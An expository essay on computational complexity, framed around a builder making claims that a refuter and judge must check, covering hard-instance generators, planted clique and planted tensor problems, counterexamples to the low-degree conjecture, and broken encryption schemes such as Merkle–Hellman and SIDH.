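This procedure finds hard cases efficiently, but it still takes a lot of computation. If the program takes *n*^*a* steps, the procedure takes up to *n*^(*da*²), where *d* is a constant. If *a* = 2 and *d* is only 1, and the program needs a million steps on a formula of length 1,000, the builder's bound is 10^12 steps. The procedure always runs the program on the formulas it outputs, so the builder does at least as much work as the refuter they defeat. Gutfreund and colleagues see a fundamental difference between settings where the generator can run longer than the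 solver and simulate it, and settings where it can't. In cryptography it can't, because the attacker may work far longer than the person who sets the problem.

They also describe a single source of formulas that works against every polynomial-time solver. It picks a short program at random, runs it, and outputs the result as a formula. For infinitely many lengths, each solver is wrong about a small share of these formulas. The source needs more than polynomial time, so it runs longer than the solvers.

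### Adding the witness

The builder can't prove from the three formulas alone that the solver made a mistake, because the procedure doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Adam Smith had suggested looking for a "dreambreaker", a procedure that outputs a formula the solver labels unsolvable, together with a solution. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan built one in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (2009), again assuming that P ≠ NP.

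They replace Φ with a series of formulas of increasing length. Each formula has a solution exactly when the solver misses some solvable formula within a certain range of lengths. If the solver keeps finding solutions to formulas in this series, each solution contains a formula that the solver misses, along with that formula's solution.

Otherwise, from some point on, the solver never finds a solution to any formula in the series. The builder then starts at a small length and finds a missed formula by exhaustive search. That formula and its solution together solve a longer formula in the series. The solver misses the longer formula too, so the builder can use it and its known solution to solve a still longer one. The builder repeats this step to reach formulas of any size. The exhaustive search is needed only at one small, fixed length, so the total time remains polynomial.

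Bogdanov and colleagues extend this to a sampler that defeats every solver with a given time limit. The sampler's running time is polynomial in that limit, and they note that it may run longer than the solvers it defeats. In the version that makes no random choices, a refuter could run the same procedure as the builder and get the same solution, so refuting the claim would take at most about as long as building it.

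The sampler is useful to a builder with much more computing power than the refuter. Bogdanov and colleagues imagine a Grouse who is willing to spend longer making up a problem than Gauss will spend trying to solve it. After Gauss fails, Grouse reveals the solution, which Gauss can check in the time he has. Bogdanov and colleagues use the sampler to construct what they call a quasi-one-way function, which may take longer to compute than the attacker is allowed, although the attacker can still check a proposed preimage. A stronger builder can therefore make a false claim, watch the refuter fail, and then prove that the claim was false, but this doesn't work if the two have equal computing power.

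### Instances that always have a solution

A builder in Pessiland who draws a formula at random and claims that it has no solution may happen to be right. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, review their proof that the builder can ensure the claim is false if some NP problem is hard on average. An efficient generator can then produce instances that always have solutions, even though no efficient algorithm can reliably find them.

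Their proof shows that either one-way functions exist, or TFNP contains a hard-on-average problem, or both. If one-way functions exist, the builder can make each instance together with its solution. TFNP is the class of search problems in which every instance has a solution that is easy to check. Factoring is an example, because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation.

The proof starts with a game in which a challenger sends a random challenge and a solver must reply with a solution. Some challenges have no solution, so even a solver with unlimited computing power sometimes loses. To prevent this, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam let the solver first send a list of bit strings called pads. After seeing the challenge, the solver chooses one pad, flips the challenge's bits wherever that pad has a 1, and solves the result.

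Suppose challenges are 10 bits long and three quarters of them have solutions. For any one challenge, the probability that ten random pads all give unsolvable results is one in 4^10, or about one in a million. There are only 1,024 challenges, so the chance that all ten pads fail for at least one challenge is less than one in a thousand. Some list of ten pads must therefore give every challenge at least one solvable result.

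This game has three messages, but a search problem has only two, the instance and the solution. So the challenger goes first and sends many challenges at once, and the solver picks one list of pads for all of them. A solution always exists, but seeing the challenges before picking the pads might give the solver an easy way to cheat.

If one-way functions don't exist, efficient cheating is impossible. Anyone with an efficient cheating program could run it backwards to find a batch of challenges that contains a given new challenge and for which the program outputs the same pads as before. They could then win the three-message game, which would contradict its hardness. If one-way functions do exist, the builder can make solved instances directly.

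Every instance of a TFNP problem has a solution, so a builder cannot credibly claim that an instance has none. But the builder can use the interval argument from the RSA-2048 example, claiming that no solution begins with 0 and that none begins with 1. At least one of these claims is false, but as with factoring, reliably picking a false one in every round would amount to finding a solution. Obfuscated arguments of this kind can therefore exist even in Pessiland, where no builder can generate hard instances along with their solutions.

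The theorem doesn't identify a specific problem that a builder could use. It also assumes hardness at every sufficiently large length but guarantees hard instances only at infinitely many lengths. It doesn't show how to get from Pessiland to Minicrypt, either. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam call the question of whether average-case hardness in NP implies one-way functions arguably the most important open problem in the foundations of cryptography.

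### What mathematicians had proved by December 2026

All of these theorems leave open whether hard problems exist. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's assault on the impossible* on 28 November that P versus NP was still unsolved and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. The existence of one-way functions would imply P ≠ NP, so it is also unproved.

That same week, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers had long considered a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP itself. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computation that uses only addition and multiplication can produce the determinant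 in a polynomial number of steps, but the proofs show that no such computation can do the same for the permanent. This limit applies to computations that must work for every table, so it doesn't show that typical tables are hard. It also doesn't cover programs that manipulate individual bits.

Experts have disagreed about how close a proof of P ≠ NP might be. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June that nobody had a viable line of attack. He advised anyone attempting a proof to start by proving that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm, and said they would fail at that too. In late November, Basu and Sabin quoted Aaronson as saying he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far".

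One known obstacle involves cryptography. Most methods for proving that a problem needs large circuits would also break pseudorandom generators if they were strong enough to prove P ≠ NP. These generators stretch a few random bits into many random-looking ones, and they exist if one-way functions do. The harder they are to break, the less these methods can prove.

A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds possible. Breaking a particular cipher wouldn't show which world we live in either, because some other function might still be one-way.

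### Why worst-case theorems are not enough

In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, with the value of one determining the other. It states that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. It follows that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard.

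NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee builders a rich supply of hard problems. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every one of these puzzles, but the puzzles that defeat a given algorithm could still be so rare that finding them takes as long as solving them, as in Heuristica. Planting an instance requires even more, because the builder has to choose the solution first, build a puzzle around it, and be confident that the result is typically hard.

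The proof does let someone who already has a hard SAT formula with a known solution turn it into a unique games puzzle with a known near-solution that is also hard to find. But making such a formula in the first place requires a one-way function.

Proving that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness would close part of this gap. Gutfreund and colleagues cite a result by Bogdanov and Trevisan that rules out a common type of proof for NP-complete problems, unless a standard conjecture about complexity classes is false. The excluded proofs use an average-case solver only by running it on inputs that are all chosen in advance. The procedure that produces three formulas avoids this restriction by examining the solver's code, but it has to run for longer than the solver does.

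Planting a solution can make a hard problem easy, as in the case of 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be satisfied. Each clause lists a value for each of three variables, and is satisfied if at least one variable has its listed value. A builder picks a secret value for every variable, then adds random clauses that these values satisfy. For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, and the secret values satisfy seven of them. Across those seven, each variable's listed value matches its secret value four times and differs three times. A refuter can therefore count how often each variable is listed as true and as false, and guess the more common value. If each variable appears in a thousand clauses, the count will be about 571 to 429, and the refuter will get almost every variable right without searching.

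## Planted clique and other problems with a hidden solution

Planting a solution in a 3-SAT formula reveals it, because the secret values appear too often in the clauses. Planting leaves much less evidence in the planted clique problem, which Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera introduced in the 1990s. The problem concerns graphs, which consist of points called vertices and edges that join some pairs of them. A clique is a group of vertices in which every pair has an edge.

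The builder tosses a coin for each pair of vertices and joins the pair if the coin lands heads. They then secretly choose *k* vertices and join them all to each other, forming a clique. The refuter sees only the finished graph and has to find the planted clique, or at least work out whether one was planted.

### A clique of 200 among a million

Suppose the graph has a million vertices and the builder plants a clique of 200. Small cliques also arise by chance. The largest clique in a random graph with *n* vertices almost always has about 2 log₂ *n* vertices. That approximation gives 40 here, and a direct calculation gives 33. A clique of 200 would arise by chance with probability about 10^−5165.

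The planted clique contains 19,900 pairs. The coin flips had already joined about half of them, so planting adds about 10,000 edges to a graph that has about 250 billion. Chance typically moves the total by about 350,000 in either direction. Someone who guessed from the number of edges whether the graph had a planted clique would be right about 50.6% of the time.

If the builder reveals the 200 vertices, a judge can confirm the clique with 19,900 lookups. Finding the clique from the graph alone is much harder. The known polynomial-time methods work only when *k* is at least some constant times √*n*, and √*n* is 1,000 here.

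### Two false claims

The builder could plant the clique and then claim that the graph has no clique of 200 vertices. Like the claim that a hash output has no preimage, this claim has a short refutation that is hard to find, and asking the builder for a witness doesn't help.

The builder could instead plant nothing and claim that the graph has a clique of 200 vertices. A refuter who watched the coin tosses knows that this is false, but only from how the builder made the graph. To prove the claim false from the graph itself, the refuter could check every clique and show that none has more than 33 vertices, but the graph has about 10^47 cliques.

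Nobody knows how to give a short proof that a clique this small is absent. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, note that a closely related problem is not known to be in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. But the judge can ask the builder to show the clique. Anyone who had planted one could do so at once, so failure to show it counts heavily against the claim. That failure counts for less if the claimant claims only statistical grounds for believing a clique is there.

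### Short refutations that are hard to find

A false claim that something exists can also have a short refutation that no known method finds efficiently. Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006) proved this for random 3-SAT formulas in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas*. A random formula with *n* variables and more than about 5*n* clauses almost certainly has no solution, so a builder who claims one exists is almost certainly wrong.

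How hard it is to prove the builder wrong depends on the number of clauses. With about *n*^1.5 clauses or more, the method in *Easily refutable subformulas of large random 3CNF formulas* (Feige and Ofek, 2007) finds a proof in polynomial time. Feige, Kim and Ofek showed that short proofs almost always exist once there are about *n*^1.4 clauses, but their method of finding one takes time 2^O(*n*^0.2 log *n*), which grows faster than any polynomial.

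Their proof that a formula has no solution starts by counting how many of the three values in each clause an assignment of values to the variables matches. In a random formula, each variable appears about equally often as true and as false, so any assignment matches about 1.5 values per clause on average. A further calculation shows that no assignment can match exactly one or two values in many more than three quarters of the clauses. A solution must match at least one value in every clause, so it must match all three in the remaining quarter. That quarter contributes 0.75 to the average of 1.5, which leaves 0.75 for the other three quarters, or just one match per clause. So a solution must match an odd number of values, one or three, in nearly every clause.

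The proof then lists small bundles of clauses, chosen so that no assignment can match an odd number of values in every clause of a bundle. The simplest bundle is two clauses that list the same three variables, with the same values for two of them and opposite values for the third. Any assignment that matches an odd number of values in one clause matches an even number in the other. If there are enough bundles, and no clause appears in too many of them, every assignment has more exceptions than a solution could have.

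Ignoring constant factors, with 100,000 variables *n*^1.4 is ten million clauses, and the proof needs about ten million bundles of ten clauses each. A computer can check the bundles easily. But the search that Feige and colleagues describe goes through every possible group of ten clauses, about 10^63 in all, and they did not know a substantially faster way to find even one bundle.

Proofs of this kind may also exist for formulas with far fewer clauses. *Witness of unsatisfiability for a random 3-satisfiability formula* (2013) uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to argue that they exist whenever there are more than 19 clauses per variable. So even if a debate gives the refuter enough room to state a refutation and the judge enough time to check it, the refuter could still lose because nobody can find it.

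### Ways to find the clique

The simplest method is to look for vertices with unusually many edges. In the example, a typical vertex has about 500,000 edges, give or take 500, and belonging to the clique adds only about 100. The vertex with the most edges out of a million has about 2,500 more than average by chance, so the clique would need several thousand vertices for its members to stand out. Kučera observed that in general this method works when *k* is at least a constant times √(*n* log *n*).

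Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm in 1998 with a spectral method, which combines weak evidence from all the edges. One version uses a table with a row and a column for each vertex, with 1 for each joined pair and −1 for each unjoined pair. The refuter gives each vertex a weight so that the squared weights add up to 1, then multiplies each entry by the weights of its two vertices and adds up the results. The highest possible total is the table's largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find in polynomial time.

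In a random graph, the largest eigenvalue is about 2√*n*, or 2,000 here. If the refuter spreads the weight equally over a clique of *k* vertices, the total is *k* − 1. For a clique of 200, that is 199, far below the 2,000 that chance patterns produce. The planted clique starts to raise the largest eigenvalue once *k* passes √*n*, because the best weights can combine the clique with chance patterns that add to the total.

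The eigenvalue also gives a short way to refute false claims of large cliques. If it is 2,000, no clique can have more than 2,001 vertices, so a builder's claim that there is one of 3,000 must be false.

A refuter with more time can find smaller cliques by guessing a few members. Suppose four vertices belong to the clique. Every other member has an edge to all four, but only about one in sixteen vertices outside the clique does. The refuter can discard the rest and look for 196 clique members among about 62,500 vertices. An algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari finds cliques as small as about 0.61√*n* vertices, which is 152 in this smaller graph, so it should succeed. But the refuter doesn't know which four vertices to pick, so they have to try a great many sets of four.

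Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, calculate that this approach takes about *n*^4 steps for a clique of this relative size, or 10^24 in the example. Their method takes about *n*^3.25, or 3 × 10^19. It counts small patterns of vertices, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on which of its edges are present. These signs tend to cancel in a random graph but are all plus inside a clique.

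At a billion steps per second, and ignoring constant factors, the new method would take about 1,000 years. The builder's 500 billion coin tosses would take about eight minutes, so the method would take about 60 million times as long. A builder who starts with an existing random graph only has to fill in the clique, which raises the ratio to more than 10^15.

So a polynomial-time method can find a hidden clique of 200 vertices in a graph of a million, but only slowly. The problem gets harder as the graph grows. If we square both numbers, the clique has 40,000 vertices and the graph has a trillion. The clique has shrunk from 20% of √*n* to 4%, and the method that took *n*^4 steps now takes *n*^6. No fixed power of *n* is enough if *k* keeps shrinking relative to √*n*.

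### At most a quasi-polynomial gap

The problem's difficulty is nevertheless limited, because the refuter can check every set of about 3 log₂ *n* vertices for a clique. Chance cliques are almost never that large, so any clique of this size must consist mostly of planted vertices, and the refuter can find the rest among its members' shared neighbours. There are *n*^O(log *n*) such sets, so the search takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

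For a thousand vertices, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10^30, and for a million it is about 10^120. The value of an exponential function such as 2^*n* has more than 300,000 digits for a million vertices.

Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm (2020), in *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences*, proposed that this search is close to the best possible. Under their hypothesis, for cliques of some size *n*^δ with δ below one half, every algorithm's running time is *n* raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to log *n*. The ratio of the work of finding the clique to the work of planting it would eventually exceed any polynomial in *n*, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how large *n* must be before this happens.

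A hash function is the better choice for a builder who only wants a large ratio. A 256-bit string gives a ratio of about 10^77, whereas a list of which pairs are joined in the million-vertex graph takes about 62 gigabytes and gives a far smaller ratio. Planted clique is interesting because a false claim about it is a claim about a pattern in data, which is closer to what people argue about than a claim about a hash function's output.

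### Evidence that the problem is hard

Nobody has proved that finding planted cliques is hard, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP. *ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015) says a general lower bound seems out of reach of existing techniques. The evidence for hardness is decades of failed attempts to find a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √*n*, and proofs that particular kinds of algorithm cannot work. No efficient quantum algorithm is known either (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, 2026).

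Some of these proofs concern statistical-query algorithms, which can request averages over the data but not individual data points. The averages they receive have small errors. The proven limits apply to closely related versions of planted clique in which the data are samples from a distribution.

Other results concern the sum-of-squares method, a way to prove that a graph has no clique of size *k*. It gives each vertex a variable equal to 1 if the vertex belongs to the supposed clique and 0 if it doesn't, then looks for an algebraic contradiction using the fact that squares are never negative. Allowing expressions of higher degree *d* makes the method more powerful but slower, with a running time of *n*^O(*d*). Even so, in a random graph it cannot rule out cliques of up to about *n*^(1/2 − *c*√(*d*/log *n*)) vertices, for some constant *c*. As Kunisky and Mao point out, this doesn't quite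 cover every size below √*n*. For the sizes it does cover, a refuter can't use this large family of short proofs against the false claim that an unplanted graph has a clique that big.

Low-degree tests calculate a number from small patterns in the graph. Counting edges is a test of degree 1, and counting triangles is a test of degree 3. The advantage of a test *f* is

(average of *f* in planted graphs − average of *f* in unplanted graphs) / (standard deviation of *f* in unplanted graphs).

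For the edge count in the example, this is about 10,000 divided by 350,000, or 0.03. When *k* is well below √*n*, no test of degree around log *n* has a large advantage.

### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that in many problems like this one, if low-degree tests fail, so does every other efficient algorithm. He added conditions to exclude known exceptions. One is that the planted structure must survive some random noise. Without noise, a computer can use ordinary elimination to detect a hidden solution to a system of linear equations, even when low-degree tests can't detect it. Elimination fails if even a few of the equations are wrong. Another is that shuffling the vertices must not change the distribution, so the builder can't give particular vertices a special role that the refuter knows about.

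Holmgren and Wein refuted one version of the conjecture in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020), but their example depended on a detail of how the conjecture defined noise, and they suggested a repair. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues found a counterexample that meets all of Hopkins's conditions in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025).

The builder hides a polynomial *p* in the graph by choosing about *n*/2 vertices and assigning each a random input *a*. The edges between each chosen vertex and a set of about 2 log₂ *n* special vertices encode *a* and *p*(*a*) in binary, with an edge for 1 and no edge for 0. The builder decides all the other edges by coin toss and then shuffles the vertices.

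If *p* has *m* coefficients, any *m* − 1 edges behave like independent coin tosses, much as two points are not enough to determine a parabola. Every test of degree below *m* therefore has zero advantage. Since *m* can be almost as large as *n*, the conjecture predicts that detecting the polynomial takes nearly exponential time. But the refuter can try every choice of special vertices in *n*^O(log *n*) time. For the right choice, an error-correction algorithm recovers *p* even if noise has corrupted most of the points.

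This left open the possibility that low-degree tests still predict which problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Mao (2026) ruled that out in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* with another algebraic construction, worked out with the help of GPT models. Tests of degree up to a power of log *n* have zero advantage, but a different test detects the structure in about *n*² steps, roughly the time it takes to read the graph. This test takes a small part of the table of edges, multiplies entries in groups, and checks whether the resulting columns satisfy a linear equation.

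The proofs that low-degree tests cannot find planted cliques still hold, but we can no longer infer from them in general that other efficient algorithms must fail too. Buhai and colleagues think decades of failed attempts on problems like planted clique are perhaps as strong as any evidence of hardness. They advise "significant caution" about new problems whose hardness has little support besides low-degree evidence. Cryptographers do use such evidence. For example, in *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem*, Bogdanov, Jones and colleagues (2024) prove that low-degree tests fail on a problem that others had proposed only a year earlier as a basis for secret sharing.

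Both of the newer counterexamples contain deliberate algebraic structure, and nobody has found anything similar in planted clique. I therefore worry more about whether a new problem invented by a builder is hard, because a refuter may find a fast algorithm for it even if it passes every low-degree test.

### Detecting a clique and finding it

The refuter could learn that RSA-2048 was composite without finding a factor. In planted clique, however, if finding the clique is hard, so is detecting that one was planted. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that if an efficient program can reliably tell planted graphs from unplanted ones, for cliques of about *n*^(1/2 − α) vertices with some small α, then an efficient program can also find the planted vertices, though possibly for a different α.

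Their proof turns weak programs into strong ones in two ways. To improve a program that detects cliques only slightly better than chance, they run it on many random pieces of a large graph and combine the results. To improve a program that rarely finds the clique, they repeatedly hide the graph inside larger random graphs, which gives the program many fresh attempts.

So if efficient programs fail on even a tiny share of planted graphs, then no efficient program succeeds on more than a negligible share. A builder therefore has little need to worry about drawing an easy graph. The refuter can still do slightly better than guessing by counting edges, with an advantage of about *k*²/*n*, but Hirahara and Shimizu show that no efficient method does much better unless the planted clique conjecture is false.

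Finding large cliques is NP-hard in the worst case when any graph is allowed, including a highly structured one. The planted clique conjecture is equivalent to saying that the problem stays hard in the worst case among graphs that are almost incompressible. A graph is almost incompressible if no program much shorter than the graph itself can print it.

### Encryption from planted clique

Planting a clique is a candidate one-way function. The input is a graph and a list of *k* vertices, and the output is the same graph with an edge between every two vertices on the list. Inverting the function means finding a clique of *k* vertices in the output. Hirahara and Shimizu note that the function is unsuitable for practical cryptography because an attacker can invert it in quasi-polynomial time. As a remedy, Juels and Peinado suggested starting with a graph in which almost every pair of vertices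 has an edge. Chance cliques are then much larger, so the attacker has to guess many more vertices, and researchers conjecture that the problem becomes exponentially hard.

Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a secret key can read, which requires more than a one-way function. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025) built such a scheme from planted clique and a second assumption. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from the second assumption alone.

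The second assumption concerns systems of linear equations in which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns and some of the answers are wrong. It states that nobody can efficiently distinguish these answers from random numbers, as long as every small group of equations involves many different unknowns. If a small group shared only a few unknowns, someone who knew about it could exploit it by combining its equations so that the unknowns cancelled out. Ghosal and colleagues generate the equations from a graph with a planted clique, which lets them build in a trapdoor that an attacker cannot detect without detecting the clique.

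They only need planted clique to take slightly more than polynomial time, at least *n* to the power (log *n*)^α for some α between 0 and 1. If both assumptions hold, we live in Cryptomania. Anyone could then encrypt a 0, claim that it was a 1, and delete their working. The key holder could refute the claim immediately, but no polynomial-time algorithm could do so without the key.

### Planted tensors

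In *The planted tensor problem over finite fields*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem with an exponential gap. A refuter can search for a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time because they need to guess only about log *n* vertices, with *n* candidates for each. Liu and colleagues replace the vertices with vectors, which are lists of *n* numbers with *q* possible values each. There are *q*^*n* possible vectors, so with *q* = 2 and *n* = 300, the refuter has about 10^90 candidates for each guess instead of 300.

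The builder publishes a tensor instead of a graph. The tensor here is a rule that takes two vectors and returns about *n*/log *n* numbers. The rule is linear in each vector and returns only zeros if the two vectors are the same. The builder secretly chooses a *d*-dimensional space of vectors and makes the rule return only zeros for every pair of vectors in it. This space corresponds to a group of vertices with no edges between them, which becomes a clique if we connect every unconnected pair of vertices in the graph and disconnect every connected pair.

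In a random tensor, the largest such space has only about 2 log *n* dimensions. A builder who plants one with *n*/3 dimensions can claim that no space that large exists. The refutation is a list of *d* vectors that generate the space. Because the rule is linear, the judge only has to check each pair on the list, which takes 4,950 checks for *n* = 300 and *d* = 100.

Liu and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for spaces with at least *n*/2 dimensions. For smaller spaces, their general search takes *q*^O(*n* log *n*) time. They conjecture that for some constant *C* of at least 3, finding a planted space with *n*/*C* dimensions takes time exponential in *n*.

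The evidence for this conjecture is much thinner than for planted clique. Liu and colleagues proposed the problem only in September 2026, and the evidence comes from the algorithms they analysed and their experiments with software for solving polynomial equations. Tensors also have a rich algebraic structure, and such structure made the hidden patterns easy to detect in both recent counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture.

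## How well hidden structure has withstood attack

Much of the evidence that planted cliques are hard to find comes from failed attempts to find them. The fullest records of attempts to find hidden structure come from two related tasks, solving formulas with planted solutions and breaking encryption schemes. In both, experts have often wrongly believed that something was well hidden.

### Planting a solution in a formula

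Researchers first worked out how to hide solutions in formulas so that they could test SAT solvers. Some solvers, such as WalkSAT, start from random values and repeatedly change a variable in an unsatisfied clause. They can find a solution but cannot show that none exists, so a fair test needs hard formulas known to have one. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, the density at which solutions disappear. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, point out that nobody can generate large formulas at that density and discard those without solutions, because identifying them would require solving the formulas.

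Simple counting reveals the secret if the formula is built the obvious alternative way, by drawing random clauses that a chosen secret satisfies. These clauses match the secret in 1.71 of their three places on average, compared with 1.5 in an unplanted formula.

Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues (2002), in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*, changed the mix of clauses to bring the average number of matches per clause back to 1.5. If a fraction *a* of the clauses match the secret in all three places, then 1/2 − 2*a* must match it in two places and 1/2 + *a* in one. For any *a* from 0 to 1/4, counting how often each variable is listed as true reveals nothing about the secret. They aimed to surround the solution with many near-solutions where a solver gets stuck because every small change makes things worse.

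In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2005), Achlioptas, Jia and Moore planted two solutions, the secret and its exact opposite. If both satisfy a clause, it matches the secret in one or two places but never three, so *a* is 0 and the pulls of the two solutions cancel. The researchers expected WalkSAT to wander more or less at random on such formulas until it happened to get near one of the solutions.

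Jia and colleagues found that WalkSAT solves these formulas in polynomial time, although solvers that fix variables one by one and backtrack from contradictions still seem to need exponential time. Their own method gives each clause that matches the secret in *t* places a weight of *q*^*t*. When *q* is about 0.618, the counts balance, and their experiments suggest that both kinds of solver then need exponential time. A smaller *q* makes the counts favour the wrong values. This misleads a solver that follows the counts, but a refuter who knows the method can reverse them.

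Balanced counts can still leave evidence in pairs of variables. Two of the values listed in a clause agree if both match the secret or neither does. In an unplanted formula, pairs agree half the time. With the mixes above, they agree with probability 1/3 + 2*a*/3, which equals 1/2 only when *a* is 1/4.

| How the builder picks clauses | Match once | Match twice | Match three times | Pairs that agree | What a refuter can use |
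|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clause the secret satisfies | 43% | 43% | 14% | 43% | Counts of single variables |
| Two opposite solutions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% | Pairs of variables |
| Weights *q*^*t* with *q* = 0.618 | 57% | 35% | 7% | 38% | Pairs of variables |
| Odd numbers of matches only | 75% | 0% | 25% | 50% | Linear equations |

Neither kind of count reveals the secret in the last row, but that row has a worse weakness. Every clause now matches the secret an odd number of times, so each clause gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination solves a thousand such equations in a fraction of a second.

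Solvers that don't look for equations can do very badly on formulas like these. Jia, Moore and Selman (2004), in *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas*, built some from equations arranged in a regular pattern. Survey propagation, then among the best methods for random formulas, failed on examples with as few as 25 variables, even though a computer could try all 34 million combinations of values. A builder who tested the formulas only on survey propagation would have badly overestimated how hard they were.

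The builder can repair the last row by adding a little noise. If *a* is 0.24, then 2% of the clauses match in two places and break the pattern. Pairs agree 49.3% of the time, which is hard to tell from half. With a thousand variables, elimination needs about a thousand clauses that all follow the pattern, and the chance that a random choice of that many will do so is about one in 600 million. Using two thousand variables only doubles the builder's work but lowers that chance to about one in 3 × 10^17. Better attacks than random choice may exist.

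### Quiet planting

Some problems need no such balancing. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) studied graph colouring, where the task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The builder gives every vertex a random colour, then adds random edges between vertices of different colours. Each vertex gets about the same number of edges whatever its colour, so counting edges doesn't reveal the colours. Using methods from statistical physics, they calculated that many properties of the planted graphs are quantitatively identical to those of ordinary random graphs, and they called a solution hidden in this way "quiet".

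The difficulty of finding a quiet solution depends on the number of edges. Some colouring is easy to find when there are few edges, and the planted one is easy to find when there are very many, but the problem seems to be hard in between. For five colours, ordinary random graphs stop having a colouring at an average of about 13.7 edges per vertex, but fast methods start to find a planted one only at about 16.

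Suppose a builder plants a five-colouring in a graph of a million vertices with an average of 15 edges each, then claims that no five-colouring exists. A refuter who knows the theory would expect the claim to be true, since it is true of almost every unplanted graph of that density. A valid list of colours for the million vertices would refute it, and a judge could check that list against the 7.5 million edges in well under a second.

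### Encryption schemes that failed

Someone who plants a colouring to fool a refuter can forget it afterwards. Public-key encryption is more demanding, because the key holder has to use the hidden structure to read messages. Ghosal and colleagues note that almost any problem that is hard on average will yield a one-way function, whereas researchers have found surprisingly few sources of public-key encryption in five decades. Nearly all of these rely on problems from fields such as number theory and coding theory, whose structure attackers can try to exploit.

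Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the earliest schemes in 1978. The key holder starts with a list in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. Anyone given a total of numbers from this list can find which ones were added by repeatedly subtracting the largest that fits. The key holder disguises the list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder on division by 61, which gives 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. To encrypt the bits 01101, a sender adds the second, third and fifth disguised numbers and sends the total, 131. The key holder multiplies 131 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again takes the remainder on division by 61, which is 40. Since 40 is 30 + 7 + 3, the bits are 01101.

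The scheme looked safe because finding which numbers in an arbitrary list add up to a given total is NP-complete, but the disguised lists are not arbitrary. In 1982 Adi Shamir showed how to find a multiplier and a divisor that turn the public list back into an easy one. Many pairs work, so an attacker doesn't need to find the original pair. Merkle had also proposed disguising the list several times over, and offered $1,000 to anyone who broke that version. Ernest Brickell won the money in 1984 with an attack that undid forty rounds of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

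SIDH, a key exchange proposed in 2011, lasted longer. Each of two people takes a secret walk through a huge network of elliptic curves and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Each also publishes where the walk sends certain agreed points, so that the other person can repeat their own walk from the published curve. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret walk from those extra points. Their program found a key of the smallest proposed size in about an hour on one processor core. Weeks earlier, the US standards agency NIST had advanced an encryption scheme based on SIDH to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers.

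In 2016, Hudoba proposed an encryption scheme inspired by a clique planted in a modified random graph. Ghosal and colleagues report that a polynomial-time attack published in 2024 recovers the scheme's secret key. No comparable attack exists on small cliques in ordinary random graphs, so the flaw was in the construction Hudoba added around the clique.

### Counting the failures

NIST's competition gives the nearest thing to a failure rate. It accepted 69 submissions in 2017, most from professional cryptographers who knew their rivals would attack their schemes. By Daniel Bernstein's count in 2023, researchers had broken 33 of the 69, or 48%. They broke 21 by the end of the first round and 12 of the other 48 later. Bernstein counted a scheme as broken if its smallest keys fell short of the required security level, so some of the 33 could have met that level with longer keys.

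Bernstein also found that 10 of the 28 submissions NIST chose for the second round had been broken (36%), compared with 25% of all submissions that were unbroken at the end of the first. Although NIST's choices should be stronger than the rest, researchers probably attacked them harder, since breaking a leading candidate brings more credit than breaking one already eliminated. If so, some of the 36 submissions still unbroken had survived only because they received little attention, and the true failure rate is higher than 48%.

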